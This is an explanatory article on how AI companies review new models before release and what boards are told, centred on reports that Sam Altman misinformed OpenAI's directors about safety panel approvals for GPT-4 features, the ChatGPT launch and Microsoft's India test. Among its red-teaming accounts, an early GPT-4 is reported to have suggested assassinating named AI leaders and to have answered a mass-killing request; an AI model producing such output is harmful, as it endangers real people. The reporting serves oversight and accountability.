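# Safety review of new AI models and what company boards are told about it

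## What is a safety review before release, and where does the board come in?

A safety review before release is the work an AI company does to decide whether a new model is safe enough for people outside the company to use. Even a trial with a few hundred customers counts as a release, because people outside the company can then use the model. Staff measure what the model can do, add protections against misuse and present the results to a safety panel, an internal group that judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Managers then decide whether to release the model. The board of directors, which ranks above the managers, appoints the chief executive and oversees how he or she runs the company.

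A company's internal safety panel may be called a "board" even though it is not the board of directors. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at the Abu Dhabi company G42, for example, is made up of four of G42's own officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. The example comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the written safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. These policies describe how the companies say their reviews should run, but they do not prove that any particular review ran that way.

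### From finished training to release

Suppose a company has just finished training a model, Heron, and follows the steps in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a written policy on severe risks. The policy defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other teams and rules cover lesser harms. The policy's details may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

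The company first runs automated tests of Heron's capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. For each test, it has set in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of skill. The testers use a variant of Heron that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. They also treat the result as a lower bound, since the same model may perform better with later tools. Heron does well at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Staff write this up in a Capabilities Report for the panel, which can decide that Heron has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a closer study. The panel decides that Heron has reached the "High" threshold for hacking, which changes what the company must do before release. This happens with real models too. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra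 had met the still higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

Outside testers may come in at this point or earlier. More than 100 external red teamers (people who attack a system as an adversary would) tested successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The company largely decides how much outsiders see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors", outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it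 expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The company then adds safeguards to Heron. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, builds a monitor for misuse, and checks the identity of customers who want the strongest version. A second document, the Safeguards Report, matches each way that Heron could cause severe harm with the protections against it. The report also has to include evidence on how well those protections work, an estimate of the remaining risk (the residual risk), and any notable gaps in the information.

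The panel now has both reports. Under OpenAI's policy, it can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find them insufficient and propose either stronger safeguards or "alternative deployment conditions", meaning a narrower release. Because a narrower release is neither full approval nor rejection, that option matters a lot for what a board later learns.

Management then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes this decision, which includes accepting the residual risk. METR quotes policies under which Amazon's senior leadership makes the "go/no-go" decision and Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet new laws, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further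 measures bring the risk down. But under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes the final judgement about what is acceptable.

The company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, when it releases the model. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of the testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise them. Since the card comes out with the model, directors can't use it to question the release beforehand unless managers show them a draft.

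Safety review can begin before a model has finished training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages (research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that, even earlier, companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

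### Why a feature or a small trial can need its own approval

A panel judges a model in a particular form, for particular users. Suppose the company wants to add a feature that lets Heron write code and run it on a customer's machines with nobody watching. The model is the same, but the panel's earlier judgment assumed that a person would read Heron's answer before acting on it, which would no longer be true. A monitor that reads conversations may also miss what a program does after it starts.

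The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests that companies could carry out a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins. A "significant new feature" falls under OpenAI's policy if it makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable. The same goes for letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In ambiguous cases, OpenAI leaves it to the panel to decide whether a feature is significant.

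Limited tests are harder to classify. A trial with a small group of known customers is a recognised safeguard, and OpenAI lists gradual expansion to wider groups of users among its methods for controlling misuse. Trying the code feature on 200 customers before offering it to millions is sensible. But those 200 are outsiders with a working copy of the feature, and one of them may be careless or malicious. OpenAI's list of covered deployments has no minimum number of users. So a company that runs a trial as part of the review has released the feature before the panel gives its view.

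### To recommend, to approve, to block, to reverse

Suppose the panel has finished reviewing Heron. It finds the safeguards good enough for the model itself but not for the code feature, because nobody has yet tested the monitor on running programs. For now, it proposes releasing the feature only to identified business customers, with a human confirming each run. Managers have set the launch for Tuesday and want it to include the feature for everyone. Whether they can go ahead with that depends on the panel's authority.

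If a panel can only *recommend*, the chief executive may weigh its finding against other concerns and still launch the feature for everyone without breaking any rule. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the Preparedness Framework sets up, is in this position. Leadership may even decide without the group's participation, since the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The case for this arrangement is that one person answers for the decision and a divided panel can't stall a release. The drawback is that the chief executive decides how much weight to give the panel's finding.

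If a release needs a person or group to *approve* it, it may not go out until they do. If the panel has this authority, the feature stays off on Tuesday for everyone outside the narrower group. It would stay off for all customers if the panel had not yet reached a view. A manager who launches it anyway has broken the procedure, and the missing approval is evidence of that.

Authority to *block* a launch has the same result as authority to approve one when the panel's finding arrives in time, because either way the panel objects and the general launch doesn't happen. If the panel is late, an unfinished review holds up the launch when the company needs approval, but when the panel can only block, the launch goes ahead unless the panel objects before Tuesday. A panel that can only block therefore gives managers a reason to move fast, and has a reason itself to object early on thin evidence.

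To *reverse* is to undo someone else's decision. Suppose the feature goes out to everyone on Tuesday, and six days later a body with this authority reads the panel's finding and orders the feature off. The order ends the exposure but doesn't undo what customers did in those six days. If the company had published Heron's weights, the order would achieve very little, because people would have copies. A reversal can also come before the launch, which is far better, but only if news of the decision travels quickly. At OpenAI, the board has this authority and may reverse a management decision or require a different course.

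A company can split these powers among several bodies. At OpenAI, the safety panel makes recommendations, the chief executive approves releases, and the board can reverse those decisions. A release doesn't require the panel's approval, and the directors can reverse a decision only if they know about it.

### What directors know, and how they know it

A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, makes or approves the largest decisions, and checks that managers follow the law and the company's own policies. It leaves running the company to those managers. Directors typically meet several times a year, and many have other jobs. They don't run capability tests, and most would not be able to interpret the raw results, so they rely on papers and briefings that managers prepare.

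OpenAI's policy creates this dependence. Its Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can review decisions and require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership, whose decisions it oversees. This is normal, and managers know the facts best, but if their account is wrong or one-sided, directors may have nothing to check it against. Some companies have written policies that involve the board more directly. METR quotes the policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models, which requires engineers who see a model pass set performance thresholds to tell both the leadership team and the board immediately. At the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on AI risks, although a working group chooses which issues reach it.

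Directors work from summaries, so single words matter a lot. One example is what a chief executive might tell Heron's board on the Monday before launch, assuming the panel does have authority to approve.

"The panel reviewed Heron and the code feature" is true but leaves out what the panel concluded. "The panel approved Heron" is also true of the model, but a director who knows that the launch includes the code feature could easily think the approval covers both. "The panel approved Heron and the code feature" is false. "The panel approved the code feature on conditions" is accurate but incomplete, because the approval holds only for identified customers with a human confirming each run, and managers plan to launch without either limit. A director who is told this has to ask what the conditions are and whether the company will have met them by Tuesday.

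"Approved" is also ambiguous when a panel can only recommend. In its announcement of the 2025 policy, OpenAI described the panel's recommendations as "ranging from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections", with the final decision left to leadership. Approval here means favourable advice, but a director could reasonably take it to mean permission that the company needed and obtained. In the best-known dispute about what a board learned of a safety review, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is alleged to have told the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features that it had not.

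### OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2022 and 2023

The board in that dispute was unusual. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company because the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose primary duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a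 profit".

OpenAI also limited the directors' own financial interests. Only a minority could hold a stake in the subsidiary at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Microsoft, the largest backer, had no board seat, although its investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of it about a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune (2023). The arrangement ended on 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

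So the directors of 2022 and 2023 had a duty to put the mission first and the power to remove the chief executive, but neither gave them access to a safety panel's findings. The board had eight members in March 2019. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, reports that it had six by then: the co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The co-founders worked at the company and could ask colleagues what a panel had decided. The independent directors did not have that daily contact, and they relied partly on Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, to tell them about the company's work.

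## What was OpenAI's board told about the GPT-4 features?

According to two journalistic accounts, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had approved several new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, an independent director, later found that the panel had not approved all of them.

### The Deployment Safety Board

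In October 2023, about a year after the disputed statement, both companies described the DSB in documents written for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft (2023) dated the panel's processes to 2021. The companies expected to need a thorough review of safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before a release, and set one up before any law or outside commitment required it. Sharing a panel also made practical sense because OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers and Microsoft put them into its own products, so either company might have released a model that the other thought unready.

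On paper, the DSB had authority to approve releases. According to OpenAI (2023), it "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", though it had no authority over whether to train a model. The Safety Advisory Group has less authority today, so "approved" in 2022 should have meant that the DSB gave permission, not just favourable advice.

It is less clear when an addition to a model needed its own approval. Microsoft wrote that crossing a capability threshold triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and downstream deployment presumably includes putting a model into a product such as Bing. In their descriptions of the panel, neither company mentions features or says where the threshold lay. But if the DSB approved one GPT-4 feature and not others, as Toner is said to have found, it must have decided on at least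 some features individually.

The DSB was also new to this work. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", while Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both can be right if the other models came after GPT-4. If OpenAI's description is correct, the dispute arose during the DSB's first real case, when people at both companies may still have been working out what counted as an approval.

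Neither OpenAI's document nor Microsoft's description of how the panel worked lists its members, how many each company appointed, or whether a release needed both companies' agreement. It would help a lot to know whether Altman was a member. He probably knew what the panel had decided if he was, but otherwise he may have been passing on what a colleague told him.

Before a review, staff prepared what Microsoft called "detailed artefacts", written records of how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. These covered adversarial testing and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. Much less is public about records of the panel's decisions. Neither description mentions minutes, votes or written approvals, so it is unclear what the company could have shown a director who asked whether the panel had approved something.

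Some evidence about the panel's methods came out in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). On 6 May the jury watched Toner's deposition, testimony she had given under oath before the trial. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the methods of OpenAI's "safety board", presumably the DSB, became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

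That suggests the methods were loosest early on, perhaps when GPT-4 came up for review. But Toner was talking about how the panel tested models, and it could have tested them badly while still keeping a clear list of what it had approved. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also gave a deposition, but her reported evidence was about whether a model had to go before the panel. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel.

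### One tester's account of what a director knew

Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 before its release and then talked to a member of OpenAI's board about it. He described this in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman. The essay is his own recollection of events a year earlier, and he doesn't name the board member.

Labenz got access to GPT-4 in August 2022 because his company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI put him on its red team. By his account, the team had about 30 members, only half of them engaged, and got little direction. He worked on it for two months, 80 hours a week. The early version of GPT-4 tried to help with any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named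 them. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version did not refuse when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible.

OpenAI's description of the testing is less alarming. Outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at building attacks that used them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. Labenz was mostly worried about how readily the model did what it was asked, whereas the experts were measuring how much damage it could do, so their findings don't contradict his.

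Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company didn't have the model "anywhere close to under control". He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet set conditions before release, but staff wouldn't tell him. He then approached a board member on the advice of friends in AI safety research. He probably did so in October or early November, since he had had access to GPT-4 for more than two months and ChatGPT came out some weeks later.

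The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and had heard it was strong, but had not used it. According to Labenz, the director was confident they could get access if they wanted it. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI's staff said he should not be trusted, and the director wrote to him that they would handle the matter internally.

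If this is accurate, the director tried to check, but had to ask the organisation whose work Labenz was criticising. The director had seen only a demonstration, and so would also have depended on a correct report of what the panel had decided.

Labenz blamed the director for not trying the model and thought Altman might not have made clear how much attention the model needed. He didn't accuse Altman of deceiving anyone, and guessed that he "probably wasn't outright lying". His story doesn't explain why the board dismissed Altman. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which interviewed Labenz that same month, cautioned in the introduction that basically every party to the dispute denied it was about a specific disagreement over safety.

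### The statement and the request for documentation

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical essay about her claims, quotes a 2024 interview in which Altman described OpenAI's plans for GPT-4. He said that by the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had long since finished training GPT-4 and was working out a gradual plan for releasing it. He also said that OpenAI had talked "a lot" with its board about a release plan. So it is plausible that OpenAI and its directors discussed new features for GPT-4 that winter, and whether the DSB had approved them.

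*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to that summary, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered the episode in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes a thread in which Farrow wrote that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. According to the thread, Toner asked for documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. Farrow's date is consistent with "winter 2022", which is very unlikely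 to mean the start of the year if Labenz got his early access in August.

Neither summary names the features, so readers can't judge from them how dangerous the features might have been. The summaries also don't describe the documentation. Toner may have received a list of the panel's decisions, with one feature marked as approved and the others as refused or still under review. That would be good evidence that the panel had not approved the others. Or staff may have found a written approval for one feature and nothing for the rest. That would be weaker evidence, particularly if the panel was as slapdash as Toner's deposition suggests, because somebody might have approved a feature without writing it down.

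These summaries also leave out what happened after Toner read the documentation. Altman may have corrected himself to the whole board, explained the mistake to Toner, or disputed what she had found. The DSB may also have approved the remaining features before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. In that case his early assurance might have done little harm, but it would still have been wrong when he gave it. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval and that Altman didn't tell the board about the test.

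### How the sources compare

Toner also discussed OpenAI's safety processes in a May 2024 interview on the TED AI Show, a podcast. Transformer published a transcript in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Unlike her deposition, the interview was not under oath. The New Yorker's investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'*.

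| Source | What it claims | How the author knows | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagey, *The Optimist* (book, 2025), as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* | Altman told the board that the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. It had approved one. | Accounts from insiders | Gives the number of features |
| Farrow and Marantz, the New Yorker (press, April 2026), as reported by IBTimes UK | Altman told the board that the panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. It had not approved the most controversial ones. | Interviews and internal documents | Gives no number, but ranks the features by how controversial they were and mentions Toner's request for documentation |
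| Toner on the TED AI Show (interview, May 2024), as transcribed by Transformer | Altman gave the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". | First-hand, as a director | Alleges several occasions, but gives no model, feature or date |
| Toner's deposition (under oath, played to the jury in May 2026), as reported by Robertson and colleagues | The safety panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and the board was often poorly informed. | First-hand, as a director | The reports of it don't mention the three features |

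These sources corroborate one another less than independent sources would. Toner was the one who asked for the documentation, so anyone who describes what it showed probably learned it from her, from someone she told, or from the documents themselves. Hagey and the New Yorker may have relied on the same people.

They may also have relied on the same memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Sutskever was a director in 2022 and could have heard Altman's statement himself. Amodei had already left to help found Anthropic, a rival AI company, so he could not have recorded it as an insider. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, says Murati and Sutskever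 spent months gathering evidence about how Altman managed the company. It also mentions a separate matter, incorrect information that Altman reportedly gave the board around the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model.

Toner's interview supports the claim about the features in a general way, since a false report that the panel had approved something would count as inaccurate information about safety processes. But she didn't mention GPT-4 in that passage, and no one could have reconstructed the episode from the interview alone. She may have said more under oath. The Verge published only a few short posts about a video that was due to last about an hour, so the lack of any mention of the features in those posts is weak evidence that she never brought them up.

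### Do "only one of three" and "the most controversial" agree?

Hagey's and Farrow's accounts can both be correct. Hagey's would be correct if Altman told the board about three features and the panel had approved only one. Farrow's would also be correct if the two unapproved features were more controversial than the approved one.

The two accounts would conflict if the one approved feature was also the most controversial. Hagey doesn't rank the three features, at least in the summary, so this is possible. Farrow gives no number, and Altman may have mentioned more features than Hagey counted. If he listed six, three of them somewhat controversial, both accounts could still be true.

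The most controversial of three "somewhat controversial" features may still be only somewhat controversial. But "the most controversial features" sounds more alarming, so readers of the New Yorker version alone could easily imagine something more dangerous than Hagey describes.

Both versions also report that approval was missing, but neither reports that the DSB had rejected the features. The DSB may have rejected them, been waiting for more tests, agreed to a narrower release, or never received a request. Telling directors that a panel has approved something it turned down is much worse than announcing an approval that everyone expects the following week.

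### What Altman and OpenAI have answered

Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have publicly answered the specific claim about the three features. Altman may have done so in his trial testimony or when he spoke to Farrow and Marantz. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* includes his denial that he benefited from OpenAI's startup fund, another of the complaints against him, but no reply about the features.

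His known response to Toner covers all her allegations without saying what he thinks she got wrong. After her 2024 interview, he said, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events." He was more specific about ChatGPT, saying the company had seen the launch as a low-key research release of technology that had already been available for months. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment on her interview.

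The New Yorker's reporters spoke to Altman on the record several times. According to Pixel Envy's blog post *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, he seemed unable to remember much when they put accusations to him, though this is one commentator's impression of his answers as a whole. It would not be strange for him to forget a remark made more than three years earlier, and forgetting it would neither confirm nor refute what Toner is said to have found.

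### A mistake or a deception?

Altman deceived the board only if his statement was false, he knew it was false, and he meant the directors to believe it. The published accounts mostly address whether it was false, and they are fairly persuasive on that point, since two sets of journalists report that Toner found approvals missing and no specific denial has surfaced. The accounts contain much less about what Altman knew when he spoke.

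Altman could have got it wrong innocently in several ways. The panel might have discussed all three features favourably but formally approved only one, with the paperwork for the others still to come. It might have approved the others on conditions, such as a limited group of customers, and Altman might have left the conditions out. He might have confused the DSB's review with another, such as Microsoft's own safety review of each product. Or a colleague might have told him that all three had been through the panel, and he repeated it without checking. The DSB was new and apparently not very orderly, so each explanation is more plausible than it would be at a company with a settled procedure.

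It is harder to believe that he assumed the approval of GPT-4 covered everything built on it. If Hagey is right, he told the board about three specific enhancements, one of which the panel had approved separately. Someone who knew about that separate approval would probably have known that the other two needed approval too. But he may not have known about it, and no published document shows what he had seen.

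Even if Altman did not intend to mislead the directors, his statement would still have misinformed them. A chief executive who tells directors that a panel has approved something should know whether it has. Altman was careless if he was guessing or had mistaken a favourable discussion for an approval.

The case for deception depends largely on a pattern. Toner said in her interview that Altman could always produce "some kind of innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident. After years of this, she said, the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. Murati's sworn evidence describes a similar error, about a model that supposedly could skip the panel. In both accounts, Altman gives someone the impression that no further safety approval is needed when it is. Honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way, with a chief executive telling colleagues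 that an approval is missing when the panel has already given it.

But people collecting complaints about a colleague don't usually record the times he was too cautious, so we would expect a one-sided list even if his errors were random. The incidents also come mostly from people who had fallen out with Altman. Murati was describing what Altman told an executive about a different model. Her account makes it more plausible that he also misinformed the directors, but it can't show what he knew about these three features.

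The statement was also easy to check. A director only had to ask for the documentation, as Toner did, so a deliberate lie would have been a foolish risk. But Altman may not have expected anyone to ask. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and Labenz's director had not got round to trying GPT-4.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* concluded in 2024 that her claim about safety processes could be "a big deal" but came with no details and no evidence beyond testimony. Hagey and the New Yorker have since supplied details. The documents Toner is said to have seen would provide that evidence, but the published summaries describe them without reproducing them. For now, it seems likely that Altman told the board something inaccurate about the panel's approvals, but it is unclear whether he knew it was inaccurate.

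### The records that would decide it

The DSB's decisions on the three features, with their dates and any conditions, would settle whether the statement was true. If the DSB approved two of them a week later, confusion over timing is quite likely. If it had already refused those two, the statement could be an innocent mistake only if Altman had not heard about the refusal.

His exact words also matter, and minutes, slides or directors' notes might show whether he said "approved" or something vaguer, such as that the features had "been through" the panel. But minutes are not always reliable. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow describes a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's later conversion into a for-profit company but was recorded as abstaining. OpenAI disputes this.

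The best evidence of Altman's intent would be whatever he received before he spoke to the board. If someone had emailed him that two features were still waiting for approval, that would be strong evidence that he lied. A briefing note that wrongly listed all three as approved would largely clear him of lying, though a careful chief executive might still have checked. What he wrote after Toner raised the matter would also help, since people usually correct an honest mistake once they discover it.

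Some of these records may already be in the thousands of pages of evidence that the court unsealed in Musk's case. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but it was ruling on Musk's claims about the nonprofit's mission and did not have to decide what the DSB had approved in 2022. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and may have seen the DSB's decisions. According to Farrow, the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and OpenAI released only an 800-word press release to the public.

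## Which releases went ahead, or nearly did, without the panel or the board?

The dispute over the three GPT-4 features is about something Altman told the directors. Former directors and employees have also complained that he didn't tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT or a test that Microsoft ran in India, and that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, nearly skipped review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

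### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on the company's board at that point, said in a May 2024 interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

She later repeated this under oath, saying in her deposition that she had found out about the ChatGPT launch from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom. She wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, but it led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, she said directors routinely didn't hear about major developments, such as the launch.

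Toner's "we" presumably refers to the directors from outside the company. It can't refer to the whole board, because Altman and two of his colleagues were also members.

Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, similarly testified at the trial that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) paraphrases her in a way that could suggest the directors objected before the launch. But Robertson and colleagues' fuller account makes clear that she was complaining about the lack of advance notice, so the directors must have objected afterwards.

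Zilis is not a neutral witness. Musk's lawyers called her, she works for his company Neuralink, and she is the mother of four of his children. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, mocked her on the stand for remembering messages that she had not recalled in her deposition. But Zilis also sent Altman a warm message of support after the board dismissed him in 2023. Her evidence about ChatGPT matches Toner's, and Toner has no such connection to Musk. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have claimed that the outside directors knew about the launch in advance.

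Altman's explanation, that the company had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release, doesn't include that claim either. It is a plausible reason for not thinking of the board, since OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4, waiting for release, and a chat window for an older one may have seemed unimportant. Altman says OpenAI discussed the GPT-4 release plan with its board, but the directors could have discussed that plan at length without hearing that ChatGPT was about to come out.

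The DSB's rules probably didn't require Altman to tell the panel about ChatGPT, because it ran on an earlier model than GPT-4, and OpenAI has called GPT-4 the first release that qualified for the panel's review. Neither Toner nor Zilis is reported to have cited a bylaw or policy that entitled directors to notice of a launch. OpenAI had not yet written its Preparedness Framework when ChatGPT launched.

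The complaint therefore rests on what a board can ordinarily expect. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk's side, said it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. He based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. Piedmont Exedra reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

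Even so, his general point is hard to dispute. Altman doesn't seem to have broken any known rule, but he could have told the directors about a new public product in a single email. ChatGPT was expected to be a minor release, which makes the omission less serious. But it also shows the weakness of letting the chief executive decide when to notify the board, because directors then hear only about the launches he thinks are important. Toner's and Zilis's reported testimony doesn't cover whether the directors asked for notice of later launches.

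### Microsoft's test in India, 2022

While OpenAI was still preparing GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version on members of the public in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft ran the test quietly through its search engine, Bing, in 2022. The users didn't know they were using GPT-4, and it is unclear how many took part. Since they were outside both companies, the test was a release, even if Microsoft thought of it as an experiment.

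Accounts differ slightly on what Microsoft released. The New Yorker calls it "an early version of ChatGPT", in a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Keach Hagey's book and Madhyamam's article both refer to GPT-4. A chatbot built on an early GPT-4 would fit both descriptions, and the New Yorker may have used the name that most readers know.

Unlike the launch of ChatGPT, this release needed approval. The DSB's authority covered releases by both companies, and Microsoft described the review as taking place before a model's first release. That does not seem to allow a trial on unsuspecting users during the review. If the reports are right, Microsoft bypassed the panel the first time its approval was needed.

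It is harder to work out who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if the leaders knew about the proposal but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. This matters a lot for judging Altman, because he could only have kept the test from the board if he knew it had happened.

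The directors learned of it by chance, when an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to the New Yorker, Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also says he was present but didn't share the information.

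The employee's question suggests that news of the test had spread inside OpenAI by then, so Altman had probably heard about it too. It also suggests that at least one employee thought the test serious enough to raise with a director. But it doesn't prove that Altman knew, and if he did, he may have considered the test Microsoft's problem or too minor for the meeting. He doesn't appear to have given a specific public answer on this.

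Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker, "It just was kind of completely ignored." He could mean that Microsoft ignored the requirement for a review, or that OpenAI ignored the breach after learning of it. The second would reflect worse on OpenAI, which could hardly have stopped a test it didn't know about but could have objected afterwards.

Hilton's non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI may help explain why so little came out for years. In a 2024 post that Hetzner's article reproduces, he said he had signed it when he left, purely to avoid losing equity he had already earned. The agreement also barred him from disclosing that it existed. Altman said that year that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision for doing so should not have been in its documents. Even unused, the provision could have made former employees reluctant to talk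 about an incident like this one.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, reportedly testified that the risk from the India test was small but that the precedent of going ahead without the review mattered. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony doesn't mention India. It says that she worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and left after learning at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. She also said in court that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a weaker approach to safety than OpenAI.

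Her reported view seems reasonable, since an early GPT-4 inside a search engine was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The precedent is more worrying, because if a company can skip the DSB whenever it thinks a model is harmless, the DSB reviews only the models the company already has doubts about. Yet the DSB existed partly to catch risks that one company had missed.

thezvi sees more lasting damage, and says the test helped to embed "Sydney", the persona of Bing's chatbot, in the data used to train later models. But Microsoft released the Bing chatbot publicly in early 2023, and that launch probably put far more text about Sydney online than a quiet test in one country.

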